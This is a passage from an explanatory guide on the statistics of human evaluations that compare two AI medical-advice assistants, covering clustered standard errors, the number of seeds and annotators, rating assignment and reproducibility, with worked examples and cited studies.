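Suppose Vp is 0.2, Vs is 0.3 and Ve is 0.6. The team collects six seeds for each of 100 prompts and has one annotator rate each output pair. The 600 rated differences aren't independent, because if the paracetamol prompt happens to suit A, all six of its differences will tend to favour A.

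An analyst who ignores this adds the variances to get 1.1, divides by 600 and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 0.043. The formula above gives 0.059. If A led by 0.1, the lead would look statistically significant with the smaller standard error, because it is more than twice as large, but not with the larger one.

A clustered standard error corrects this by treating all the ratings for one prompt as a group. When every prompt has the same number of seeds, the team can average the differences within each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of the 100 averages by the square root of 100. It could also use a bootstrap that draws whole prompts, as in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), with eight responses from each model to each of 200 prompts. Each draw must keep both assistants' outputs for a prompt together, or the advantage of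 pairing is lost.

Published studies make this mistake. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, an expert graded 30 answers to each of 30 questions about dental X-rays. The paper reports 34.1% accuracy with a 95% confidence interval of 31.0% to 37.2%, which is what 900 independent answers would give. But half the questions received the same grade all 30 times, so repeating them added no information about how ChatGPT would do on other questions. Clustering by question would widen the interval to at least 13 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The narrow interval is valid only as an estimate of accuracy on those 30 questions.

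*The Granularity Gap*, a test of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter users or agree with them, is open about the same problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) has 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt, and responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. The number of responses has to be divided by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (responses per prompt − 1) × correlation

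The design effect is about 5.15, so the 8,830 responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the paper's confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects had the same direction when analyzed by prompt. For the medicines team, the correlation is 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.18, and the design effect is 1.91, so its 600 rated pairs carry about as much information as 314 prompts with one seed each.

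Prompts can also come in groups. Miller found that clustered standard errors for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, were three times as large as the ordinary ones. If the medicines team writes five prompts about each drug, it should cluster the standard errors by drug.

### Estimating the variances in a pilot

The team needs estimates of Vp, Vs and Ve before it can choose the number of seeds. The pilot that tested the instructions can't provide them because the team deliberately included many outputs with errors. Estimating them requires a separate pilot with a random sample of prompts and outputs.

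Suppose an evaluation has 20 prompts with three output pairs each, and two annotators rate every pair. Each "rating" below is A's score minus B's.

1. **Rating variance.** The team calculates the variance of the two ratings of each pair and averages this over all 60 pairs. The result is 0.6, which is the estimate of Ve.
2. **Seed variance.** It averages the two ratings of each pair and calculates how much these averages vary within a prompt. The result is also 0.6. Half of the rating variance remains in an average of two ratings, so Vs is 0.6 − 0.6/2 = 0.3.
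3. **Prompt variance.** It averages all the ratings for each prompt and calculates the variance of the 20 averages, which is 0.4. A third of the variance from step 2 remains in an average of three pairs, so Vp is 0.4 − 0.6/3 = 0.2.

Each variance calculation should divide by one less than the number of values. If a subtraction gives a negative result, the usual practice is to set that variance to zero.

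Without the subtractions, some of the random variation between generations would count as prompt variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested this on maths questions with five answers per question. Omitting the subtractions produced errors of around 70% in the estimated question variance, even with 2,000 questions.

Estimates from a small pilot are still rough. With 20 prompts, the estimate of Vp could easily be off by half. Using too few seeds can also make the estimates unreliable. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, studied an AI system that searches for evidence before it answers. With two searches for each of 48 questions, the questions seemed to account for 69.5% of the variance and the searches for 16.5%. With five searches per question, the shares were 31.6% and 55.0%.

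If the main study will have only one rating per pair, the team can save money by having one annotator rate each pair in the pilot. The team then can't estimate Vs and Ve separately, but it needs only their sum to choose the number of seeds.

### The best number of seeds

Suppose each prompt costs cp, including its reference answer, and each rated output pair costs co. With one rating per pair, a study of n prompts and m seeds costs n × (cp + m × co). A budget of C therefore buys C ÷ (cp + m × co) prompts. Putting this number into the variance formula gives:

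variance = (cp + m × co) × (Vp + (Vs + Ve)/m) ÷ C

Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms, two of which don't contain m. Of the others, m × co × Vp grows as the team adds seeds, because it can afford fewer prompts, while cp × (Vs + Ve)/m shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of seeds:

m = √[(cp/co) × (Vs + Ve)/Vp]

More generations per prompt are worthwhile when prompts are expensive compared with ratings, or when ratings vary a lot within a prompt compared with between prompts. The formula doesn't include the budget, so a team with more money should add prompts and keep the number of generations per prompt the same.

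In the medicines study, a prompt and its reference answer take a pharmacist 40 minutes and cost $40. Annotators without medical training earn $15 an hour and spend ten minutes on each output, so rating a pair of outputs costs $5. With the variances from the pilot, the best number of seeds per prompt is √(8 × 4.5), or 6. Each prompt then costs $70 in total, and $7,000 buys 100 prompts.

| Seeds per prompt | Prompts | Rated pairs | Standard error | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
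|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 155 | 0.084 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 140 | 280 | 0.068 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 127 | 381 | 0.063 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 0.059 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 77 | 770 | 0.061 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.20 |

With one seed per prompt, the team would need about 314 prompts to match the precision it gets with six, at a cost of about $14,100. For simplicity, the figures in the table assume that the full $7,000 goes to the main study. A pilot would leave money for fewer prompts.

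Using more than one or two seeds matters much more than the exact number. Anything from three to ten gives a standard error within about 6% of the lowest possible, so a rough pilot is enough to choose the number. If Vp were really 0.4, the best number of seeds would be about four, but using six would raise the standard error by only about 1%.

If prompts are free and plentiful, the formula gives zero seeds per prompt, which in practice means one. At $5 per rated pair, the team can afford 1,400 pairs however it divides them among prompts, so the seed and rating terms stay the same. Only the prompt term depends on this division, and it is smallest when every pair comes from a different prompt. One seed for each of 1,400 prompts gives a standard error of 0.028, compared with 0.039 for six seeds on each of 233 prompts.

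The medicines team could get close to this by paying pharmacists to rate without reference answers. If a rated pair then cost $20 and a patient's question cost $5 to collect and check, about one seed per prompt would be best. The budget would cover 280 prompts, with a standard error of 0.063 if the variances stayed the same. That is almost as precise as the six-seed design, and mistakes in the reference answers could no longer distort the ratings.

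### How small a difference the study can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For the standard 5% significance test, this requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors, and the true difference must be another 0.84 above it to give an 80% chance of passing.

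With 80% power, the team can detect a difference of about 0.17 points using six seeds on 100 prompts, or about 0.24 points using one seed on 155 prompts. If A's true lead is 0.2 points, the first design has about a 92% chance of detecting it and the second about 66%. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that the assistants are equally good, especially in the one-seed design.

Power can be very low when systems are close. Liu and colleagues measured power on summaries that their annotators had checked for facts from a reference. They repeatedly sampled articles, tested whether two systems differed significantly, and counted how often they did. They grouped pairs of systems by their difference in ROUGE-1 recall, the share of a reference's words that a summary contains. For systems one to two points apart, power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and 0.50 with 500. With 50 to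 100 articles, power reached 0.80 only when the systems were more than five points apart.

If every pair in the closest group had the same true difference, five times as many articles should have raised power from 0.20 to about 0.70. Power reached only 0.50, possibly because a gap in shared words doesn't guarantee a gap in the facts that annotators find. Where there is little or no real difference, a larger sample barely helps. The analysis also assumes that every pair of systems truly differs, so the figures are a rough guide.

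Miller's formula for the smallest detectable difference has the same structure as the one for the medicines study, but without the rating term. In one example with 198 questions and right-or-wrong scores, raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 percentage points under Miller's assumptions. Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 points because of an error in calculating the question variance, but the reduction is similar.

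All of these calculations rely on averages following a bell curve, which isn't guaranteed in small samples. Wang considers the approximation reasonable above about 100 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that the usual error bars are too narrow for small tests. The medicines study is in the disputed range because its sample size is its 100 prompts, not its 600 rated pairs. The team should be cautious about a result that only just reaches significance.

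### What measurements of models show

Wang measured how much noise came from the choice of questions and how much from random generation, across many automated tests and pairs of models. In paired comparisons, random generation usually contributed more. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from generation. Averaging the scores of several answers per question could therefore make these tests much more sensitive.

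Ning and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared two ways for an AI system to plan its searches. Each of their three designs processed about 34 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

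Adding questions reduces noise more than adding searches or answers. The variance formula explains both this result and Wang's. Wang considers tests with a fixed set of questions, where only extra answers can reduce noise. Ning and colleagues could take more questions from existing collections without paying anyone to write them, so their prompts were nearly free. They tested only one comparison with one family of models, but a forecast from an earlier pilot of 96 questions was within 4% of all three standard errors.

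Both papers scored answers automatically, so neither shows how much human annotators' ratings would vary. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) recommend many responses per item in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, but they count annotators' ratings as responses too.

Seed variance also depends on the quality being measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 outputs per model for each wording. Random variation between outputs from the same model and prompt accounted for 10.6% of the variance in originality but 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas. A team should therefore run its own pilot instead of borrowing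 variances from a study of another quality. All ten prompts were versions of the same task, so these figures don't show how much results would vary between different questions.

Generating the same number of outputs for every prompt may waste money on prompts whose outputs are always similar. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that divides a budget between new tasks and repeated runs, and uses disagreements between runs to calculate the confidence interval. On a coding test with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method's intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from random sampling. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes running each question a few times, then spending the rest of the budget in proportion to how much each question's results varied.

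That second approach is risky when the team starts with only a few outputs per prompt. In the paracetamol example, there is a 64% chance that A's first two outputs are both good. If they are, the team would see no variation, collect no more outputs, and give A a perfect score on a prompt where one answer in five is dangerous. Using the same number of seeds for every prompt is safer for a small study of medical advice.

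### Temperature, fixed seeds and the best output

A model's temperature controls how random its choice of words is. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so its outputs vary much less, although Haase and colleagues note that the hardware can still cause differences. Setting the temperature to zero may seem like a way to avoid running extra seeds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero and gives an example. Suppose an assistant's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly ranges evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. At the normal temperature, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance from random generation is 1/6. At temperature zero, the assistant always gets a question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. The variance from generation disappears,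 but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, but generating more answers per question can no longer reduce any of it.

Ning and colleagues similarly found that more consistent answers did not make their comparison more precise. With the evidence held constant, setting the temperature to zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.38 points.

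A lower temperature can also change the average score. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) compared random generation with always choosing the most likely word. On a set of reasoning puzzles, a small, older Llama model scored 29.0% with random generation and 24.8% when it always chose the most likely word. The medicines team should therefore test A and B at the settings patients will get. If an assistant will run at temperature zero, extra seeds have little value and the money is better spent on prompts or ratings.

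Fixing the seed may give the team the same output every time if the model, settings and software stay the same. This helps others repeat the study, but the team still has only one output. If seed 42 happens to produce A's good answer about paracetamol, rerunning it will repeat that answer and miss the dangerous one. Wang calls fixed seeds brittle because they work only on exactly the same model, so even a small update can change the output. Giving A and B the same seed doesn't equalise their luck, because different models turn the same random numbers into different text. The team should choose several seeds before it sees any outputs, record them, and rate everything they produce.

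Rating only the best output for each prompt can hide how often an assistant gives bad answers. Suppose an assistant earns a 5 half the time and a 1 the other half. Its average is 3, but the best of six outputs will average about 4.94. By that measure it would beat an assistant that always earns a 4, even though half of its own answers are terrible. A user who asks once gets one output and can't tell whether it is the best of six.

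The best output is a fair measure when a person or program can reliably identify it. Wang describes one model that solves every problem 10% of the time, and another that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, at 50%, but if a computer can check the answers, as with formal proofs, the first can solve every problem with enough attempts. For the medicines team, the best output would be a fair measure only if a pharmacist chose among several outputs before the patient saw one, and the study would then have to include the pharmacist's choices and mistakes.

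For safety, the team may care more about the worst outputs, so it should report the share of all outputs that are dangerous as well as the average rating. The share of prompts with at least one dangerous output is harder to interpret because it rises with the number of seeds. If 5% of an assistant's outputs are dangerous on every prompt, 5% of prompts will have a dangerous output with one seed, and about 26% will have at least one with six seeds.

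## How many annotators, and who rates what

The six-seed design gives the medicines team 600 pairs of outputs to rate. Three people could rate 200 pairs each, or 30 people could rate 20 each. Each pair gets one rating either way, but if one of three annotators likes A's style, that preference affects a third of the results.

A study therefore has to choose both how many ratings each output gets and how many different people do the rating (the size of the annotator pool). Researchers often report only the first. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, point out that 100 summaries with three ratings each could have been rated by three annotators or by 300. Of the 95 summarisation studies they surveyed, 58 didn't give the total number of annotators.

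### A second opinion or a second output

Suppose the team has 100 prompts and can pay for three ratings of an A-B pair per prompt. It could collect one output from each assistant and have three annotators rate that pair, or collect three outputs from each assistant and have one annotator rate each pair. The pilot's variances were 0.2 for prompts, 0.3 for seeds and 0.6 for ratings, so the variance of the mean difference is:

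three ratings of one pair: 0.2/100 + 0.3/100 + 0.6/300 = 0.007

one rating of each of three pairs: 0.2/100 + 0.3/300 + 0.6/300 = 0.005

The standard error falls from 0.084 to 0.071, and generating the extra outputs adds almost no expense. Both options average out annotators' mistakes equally well, but only the second averages out chance variation in the quality of the assistants' outputs.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems. Three translators rated each output. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and checked whether repeating a study would give the same ranking of systems. For the same number of ratings, rankings were consistently more stable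 when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were rated twice.

Riley and colleagues measure stable ranking probability, the share of repeats in which every significant difference from the first study points the same way in the second. Oddly, a study that finds no significant differences counts as perfectly stable, but they tried about a dozen other measures and got the same answers.

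Steen and Markert found the same pattern with crowd workers, who might need a second opinion more than the expert translators if they are less careful. The workers rated summaries for coherence and repetition. In simulated studies with the number of annotators and judgements held constant, spreading the judgements over different summaries gave more statistical power than collecting several for each one, and the system scores were at least as close to those from the full study.

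### Studies that recommend many ratings per item

Homan and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They simulated comparisons between two models using people's ratings of online comments for toxicity or offensiveness. For a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per comment could detect a difference between the models more reliably than covering more comments. With 1,000 comments, they needed at least 25 responses per comment to detect a difference in the models' average error. When they instead counted how often one model came closer than the other to the human answer, covering more comments helped more than collecting more responses per comment.

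Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, ran similar simulations on five labelled datasets and found that the best number of responses per item depended mainly on how they scored the models. When they checked whether a model's most common answer matched the most common human answer, one or two responses worked best on four of the five datasets. When they compared the full spread of answers, the best number was between 40 and 240.

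Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items for measuring the majority view and more annotators per item for measuring the range of opinion in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for general readers. They also warn that the usual one to five annotators per item is often too few. That warning is too broad, because a single response per item was often best for measuring the majority view in their own simulations.

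Even for measuring the range of opinion, the best number of responses per item depends on the statistic. The evidence that the two models differed was strongest with 40 to 240 responses per item, but for the same measure and budgets, confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight.

These simulations treated every response as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks each annotator across items. In one of its datasets, the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The best number of annotators per conversation for measuring average error was 40 when the simulation drew new annotators for each conversation, but 100 when it used the same annotators throughout. On a set of toxic comments, the best number rose from 9 to 20 when the simulation accounted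 for people rating comments in batches.

The figure of 100 needs some caution because it was the highest number the researchers tested. Their budget in this case was also only 1,000 ratings, which leaves ten conversations, too few to be likely to represent everything people ask a chatbot.

### Why the findings conflict

Riley and colleagues, like Steen and Markert, had people rate systems' outputs, while in the toxicity and safety simulations people's labels form the answer key, and models are judged by how well their answers match it. The simulations also generate as many responses per item from each model as there are human labels. Some of the benefit of 100 responses may therefore come from extra model outputs, which the medicines team already gets by using several seeds.

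The tasks also differ in subjectivity. People can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive, so a 60-40 split among annotators contains information that a single label would lose. Whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin is a factual question, so the same split would mean that either 40% or 60% of the annotators are wrong.

Subjectivity matters most when researchers score the spread of opinion. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain comment toxic. Model A predicts 60%, which is exactly right, and model B predicts 90%. With one label per comment, the answer key shows 100% toxic six times out of ten and 0% the other four times. The average errors over many such comments are:

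A: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 percentage points

B: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 42 percentage points

B looks better even though A is perfect. Adding more comments would only make this wrong result look more certain. With 100 labels per comment, the answer key is close to 60%, so A's average error falls to about 4 points and B's to about 30.

The medicines team doesn't have this problem because it averages the ratings themselves. If one annotator rates an output too high and another rates a different output too low, the errors cancel in the average across prompts, so neither output needs a second rating.

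The way researchers simulate annotators explains some of the remaining conflict. In the safety simulation that used the same people throughout, the number of ratings per conversation equaled the number of people in the pool, so raising it from 40 to 100 also added 60 people. The higher best number of ratings may therefore reflect a need for a larger pool, which researchers could meet without collecting 100 ratings of every conversation.

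Riley and colleagues' simulated studies drew on the same seven translators for German and six for Chinese, so they don't show how often the ranking would change if someone repeated the study with new translators. The results are good evidence about how many ratings to collect per output, but not about how many annotators to hire.

The medicines team wants to compare average correctness, so one rating per output is the better use of its money. It would need several ratings of the same output if it wanted to measure how opinions vary, judge a particular answer reliably, or test whether a model could replace its annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a method for testing whether a model could do so, and used three human ratings per item in its main experiments. It recommends at least 100 items, because models that passed with 300 usually passed with about 100 too.

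### How many annotators to hire

Annotators differ in how much they favour A over B, even when they are equally strict overall. One may accept A's short answers, while another marks them down. The variance formula in the previous section left this out and needs one more term, the variance of these preferences divided by the number of annotators.

Suppose this variance is 0.03, which means that an annotator's personal gap between A and B typically differs from the average gap by about 0.17 points. Without this term, the six-seed design with 100 prompts has a variance of 0.0035. The standard errors with three and 30 annotators are:

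3 annotators: √(0.0035 + 0.03/3) = 0.116

30 annotators: √(0.0035 + 0.03/30) = 0.067

More prompts can't remove the new term, so with three annotators the standard error would stay above 0.1 even with a million prompts. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves a similar result for models trained to predict people's preferences. With a fixed number of people, some error remains however many examples each person rates.

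A larger pool costs more to train. If training and testing take two hours at $15 an hour, each annotator adds $30, which leaves less of the $7,000 for prompts.

| Annotators | Outputs each, with 100 prompts | Standard error with 100 prompts | Prompts the team can afford after training | Standard error after paying for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 0.116 | 98 | 0.116 |
| 6 | 200 | 0.092 | 97 | 0.093 |
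| 10 | 120 | 0.081 | 95 | 0.082 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.071 | 91 | 0.073 |
| 30 | 40 | 0.067 | 87 | 0.071 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.063 | 74 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.062 | 57 | 0.080 |

Anything from 20 to 60 annotators gives nearly the same precision. Twenty is the most practical number because the team can still train that many people properly and answer their questions.

The invented 0.03 may be optimistic. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated how annotators' preferences vary in several large sets of ratings. Its low and high settings correspond to variances of roughly 0.03 and 0.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, and most of its datasets resembled the high one. At 0.19, the standard error after training costs would be about 0.12 with 20 annotators and 0.09 with 60, so the larger pool would be worth having. None of these datasets covered medical correctness,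 and a reference answer should leave less room for taste. But a pilot with two annotators is too small to show how much preferences vary, so the team should avoid a very small pool.

Card and colleagues also simulated three annotators rating 100 items, the most common design they found in papers from a 2019 conference. In the high-variance setting, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on the medicines team's scale. By a rough calculation from their settings, the three annotators' preferences cause about 85% of the variance, so adding items would barely help. They recommend more annotators per item. However, every simulated annotator rated every item, so we can't tell from their results whether the benefit came from more ratings per item or from a larger pool of annotators.

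Small annotator pools can also produce false positives. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good, with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. A standard significance test should give a false positive in about 5% of such studies. With only three annotators in total, the rate was about 40%. Even with 60 annotators, it was about three percentage points too high.

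The tests gave misleading results because they treated each rating as independent evidence. If two of three annotators happen to prefer A, hundreds of ratings will favour A, but they reflect the tastes of only two people. This is the same mistake as treating six outputs for one prompt as six prompts.

If each annotator has their own set of prompts, the team can average each person's A-B differences, then divide the standard deviation of the 20 averages by the square root of 20 to get the standard error. If annotators share prompts, the team needs a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between annotators and between prompts at the same time.

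### Who rates which outputs

Suppose A and B are equally good, but a lenient annotator gives an average score of 4.5 and a strict one gives 3.5. If the lenient annotator rates 60% of A's outputs and 40% of B's, and the strict annotator rates the rest, A will average 4.1 and B 3.9 solely because of how the outputs were assigned.

Riley and colleagues tested three decisions that affect this kind of error.

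| Decision | Options they compared | Most stable rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs go together | One annotator rates every system's output for a document; each annotator rates equal numbers from every system, but on different documents; no rule | One annotator for every system's output, with about twice the stability of no rule for English-German |
| How to divide the work | Equal or unequal shares | Equal shares for English-German, very unequal shares for English-Chinese |
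| How to adjust the scores | No adjustment; the same average for every annotator; an adjustment for how many errors each one marks; z-scores | Z-scores, often by a small margin |

The same annotator should rate both A's and B's outputs for a given prompt, so that the annotator's strictness affects both assistants equally. Giving each annotator equal numbers of A's and B's outputs from different prompts also helps, and in the translation tests it worked much better than assigning outputs without a rule. But it doesn't correct for an annotator being stricter on some prompts than on others. Someone who is especially strict about pregnancy questions might rate A's answers to those and B's answers about hay fever, which would unfairly lower A's scores relative to B's.

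The translation systems produced only one output per document, so the experiments don't show how to divide six seeds among annotators. The simplest choice is for one annotator to rate all 12 outputs for a prompt, because they need to read the reference answer only once. If they misunderstand it, though, all 12 ratings may suffer. The team could divide the six pairs between two annotators, but would then need the mixed-effects model.

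Riley and colleagues recommend dividing the work equally among translators, with clear instructions and training to reduce disagreement about individual documents. They recommend this despite the conflicting result for English-Chinese, which probably reflects how those translators behaved. The English-Chinese translators agreed less than the English-German translators about individual documents, but more about the overall ranking of systems. Because any one of them would produce a similar overall ranking, a study that relied mostly on one translator per set of documents gave stable results.

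The medicines team has another reason to divide the work equally. If shares are unequal, the effective size of the pool is:

effective pool size = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If one of 20 annotators does half the work and the other 19 split the rest equally, the effective number of annotators is 3.8. The team would have paid to train 20 people but would get about as much protection from individual preferences as four who shared the work equally would provide. This can easily happen on crowdsourcing platforms that let people do as many tasks as they like, so the team should limit the number of tasks per person.

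The team should assign prompts to annotators at random, because fast workers may take the easy ones if annotators choose their own. It should also show each annotator A's and B's outputs in a different random order.

**Normalised scores are best treated as a check.** A z-score is an annotator's rating minus that person's average, divided by the standard deviation of their ratings. It puts strict and lenient annotators on the same scale. In the translation tests, it helped most when the systems' outputs for a document were split among annotators or when workloads were very unequal. When the work was assigned well, the benefit was usually modest.

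If every annotator rates both assistants on the same prompts, subtracting each annotator's average rating doesn't affect the comparison, because the average cancels when the team subtracts B's score from A's. Dividing by each annotator's standard deviation can distort the comparison. Suppose one annotator sees only good answers and gives ratings with a standard deviation of 0.25, while another sees several dangerous answers and gives ratings with a standard deviation of 1.5. After division, a one-point difference becomes four units for the first annotator but only 0.67 for the second, so small faults in the first set would count six times as much as equal differences in the second.

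Z-scores also can't correct a preference for A over B, and they hide whether either assistant is good enough to use. The medicines team should use the original ratings for its main result and check whether z-scores change the winner. If they do, it should find out which annotators' ratings caused the change.

### Overlap for measuring agreement

The medicines team can measure agreement only if some outputs are rated by more than one annotator. *RAVEL* (2026), a test of models' writing, had two annotators score every text, and each annotator scored all nine texts for any instruction they were given. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. But rating everything twice doubles the number of ratings, and the team can learn enough by having two annotators rate only some of the outputs.

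The team could choose 60 pairs at random before rating starts and give each to a second annotator, for $300. It should spread these pairs so that each annotator overlaps with several others, and annotators should not be able to tell which pairs they are. The second ratings are only for measuring agreement. Leaving them out of the A-B comparison keeps each annotator's prompts separate, so the simple standard error calculation still works.

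All annotators also rate the same outputs in the qualification test, but those ratings can't replace the overlap. The study excludes annotators who failed the test, so agreement among those who passed will be higher on the test outputs than on new ones.

Low agreement on the overlap wouldn't necessarily make the comparison useless. When Steen and Markert had annotators rate summaries for coherence, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.22. But when they repeatedly split the ratings into two halves that shared neither annotators nor documents, the halves' system scores had an average correlation of 0.96, because averaging removed much of the noise in individual ratings. The test covered five systems, some far apart in quality, so results for two close assistants might be less stable.

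A correlation between only two assistants would be meaningless, but the team can still repeatedly split its 20 annotators into two groups of ten and compare A's lead in each. If the two groups often favor different assistants, the result depends too much on the choice of annotators for the team to be confident about the winner.

With 20 annotators, the team could afford this plan:

| Part of the study | Amount | Cost |
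|---|---|---|
| Prompts with reference answers | 80 | $3,200 |
| First ratings | 6 pairs per prompt, or 960 outputs | $2,400 |
| Second ratings | 60 pairs, or 120 outputs | $300 |
| Training and testing | 20 annotators | $600 |
| Pilots and hidden repeats | Whatever the remaining money covers | $500 |

Each annotator rates all the outputs for four prompts and six outputs from the overlap, which takes about nine hours in total. If the variances are as expected, the standard error is 0.077, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.21 points. That is worse than the 0.17 points in the previous section, which did not account for annotators' preferences or the cost of training them.

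## Recording a study so that others can repeat it

Suppose the medicines team finds that A leads B by 0.2 points, and a hospital wants to check this before it recommends A to patients. It could re-run the team's analysis, repeat the study with new annotators, or test the same conclusion with a different design.

The hospital needs only the ratings and the code to re-run the analysis. It should get exactly 0.2, and if it doesn't, someone has made a mistake. Ma and colleagues were able to find the statistical errors in Fomicheva and Specia's translation study because they had its data and code.

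To repeat the study, the hospital would have 20 new people rate the same outputs, with the same screen, instructions and reference answers. Ratings and training would cost about $3,300, less than half the original budget, because the reference answers already exist. With the variances assumed earlier, the new lead would differ from 0.2 by chance, falling between about 0.05 and 0.35 in 95% of repetitions.

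A different design might use the hospital's own prompts, new outputs and pharmacists as annotators. If A still wins, the hospital has much better evidence that A is the better assistant in general, but if A loses, any of the changes could be the cause. The reproducibility challenge run by BlackboxNLP (2026), a research workshop, encourages this kind of test by having teams check whether published findings hold for other datasets, languages and settings.

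Researchers call repeating a study "reproduction" or "replication", but they disagree on what each word means. Belz's *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) finds definitions that contradict each other, and proposes listing which conditions stayed the same and which changed. One of its examples is a neck ring in the British Museum, whose recorded weight ranges from 87.2 to 92 grams. Conservators removed dirt and corrosion from the ring in 1991, which explains most of the difference. Without a record of the cleaning, a curator might have attributed that difference to the scales.

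### What published papers leave out

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked how much researchers disclose about their human evaluations. They listed 20 items that a paper could report, then coded 284 papers by hand from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. All the papers had people evaluate longer texts such as summaries, stories or chatbot replies.

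The median paper reported 7 of the 20 items. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Not every item applies to every study, but Mei and colleagues would expect most papers to report 15 or 16.

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which qualities annotators judged | 98% |
| How many items they rated | 85% |
| How many annotators took part | 77% |
| Why the researchers chose those qualities | 52% |
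| The guidelines for annotators | 52% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Where the annotators came from, such as a crowdsourcing platform | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| The annotation screen or its code | 28% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | Just under 10% |
| A power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

Among the papers that gave these numbers, the medians were 3 annotators and 170 rated items. Of the papers with more than one annotator, 51% reported agreement between annotators. For nearly three quarters of the papers, anyone repeating the study would have to guess what the annotators' screen looked like or ask the authors.

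The coders gave credit for any mention of an item, so a single vague sentence of instructions could count as guidelines. Reporting is therefore probably worse than the table suggests. However, some items depend on what the researchers did as well as what they disclosed. For example, a team that never did a power analysis loses credit because it has none to report. The median of 7 reflects both poor reporting and missing safeguards.

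The survey also covers only one family of conferences, so it can't show whether medical journals do better. On yes-or-no questions, the coders matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, in a test on only five papers. Mei and colleagues give different figures for their coders (73% and 0.54) in a passage they offer as a template for good reporting. Errors on this scale could easily account for the gap between 52% and 46% in the table, but not for the gap between 98% and 11%.

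### Asking the authors

If a paper leaves out details, a researcher can ask its authors for them. ReproHum, a UK-based research project, tried this on a large scale. It planned to repeat a set of published human evaluations and find out which designs gave the most repeatable results.

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how a plan to repeat earlier human evaluations failed. The researchers found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and ruled out any that were unsuitable, needed specialists such as doctors, or would cost more than $2,000 in annotator payments. Of the 116 papers left, they could have repeated fewer than 5% from public information alone. In 59 papers, they couldn't tell how many people had taken part.

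Researchers emailed authors about 116 papers, and 39% replied. Only 20 papers' authors supplied enough information to continue. Those who couldn't help had usually left the job or degree in which they did the work, and nobody had kept the files. After more rounds of questions, the researchers had complete details for 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

The ReproHum team chose six experiments to repeat and, while preparing them, found flaws in five. Some flaws were serious enough to make the original conclusions unreliable. The team then decided instead to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, run it twice and compare the two new runs.

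Reporting may have improved since then. The number of annotators was unclear in about half of ReproHum's papers, but missing from only 23% of those in the newer survey by Mei and colleagues. The two projects selected papers differently, so the comparison is rough.

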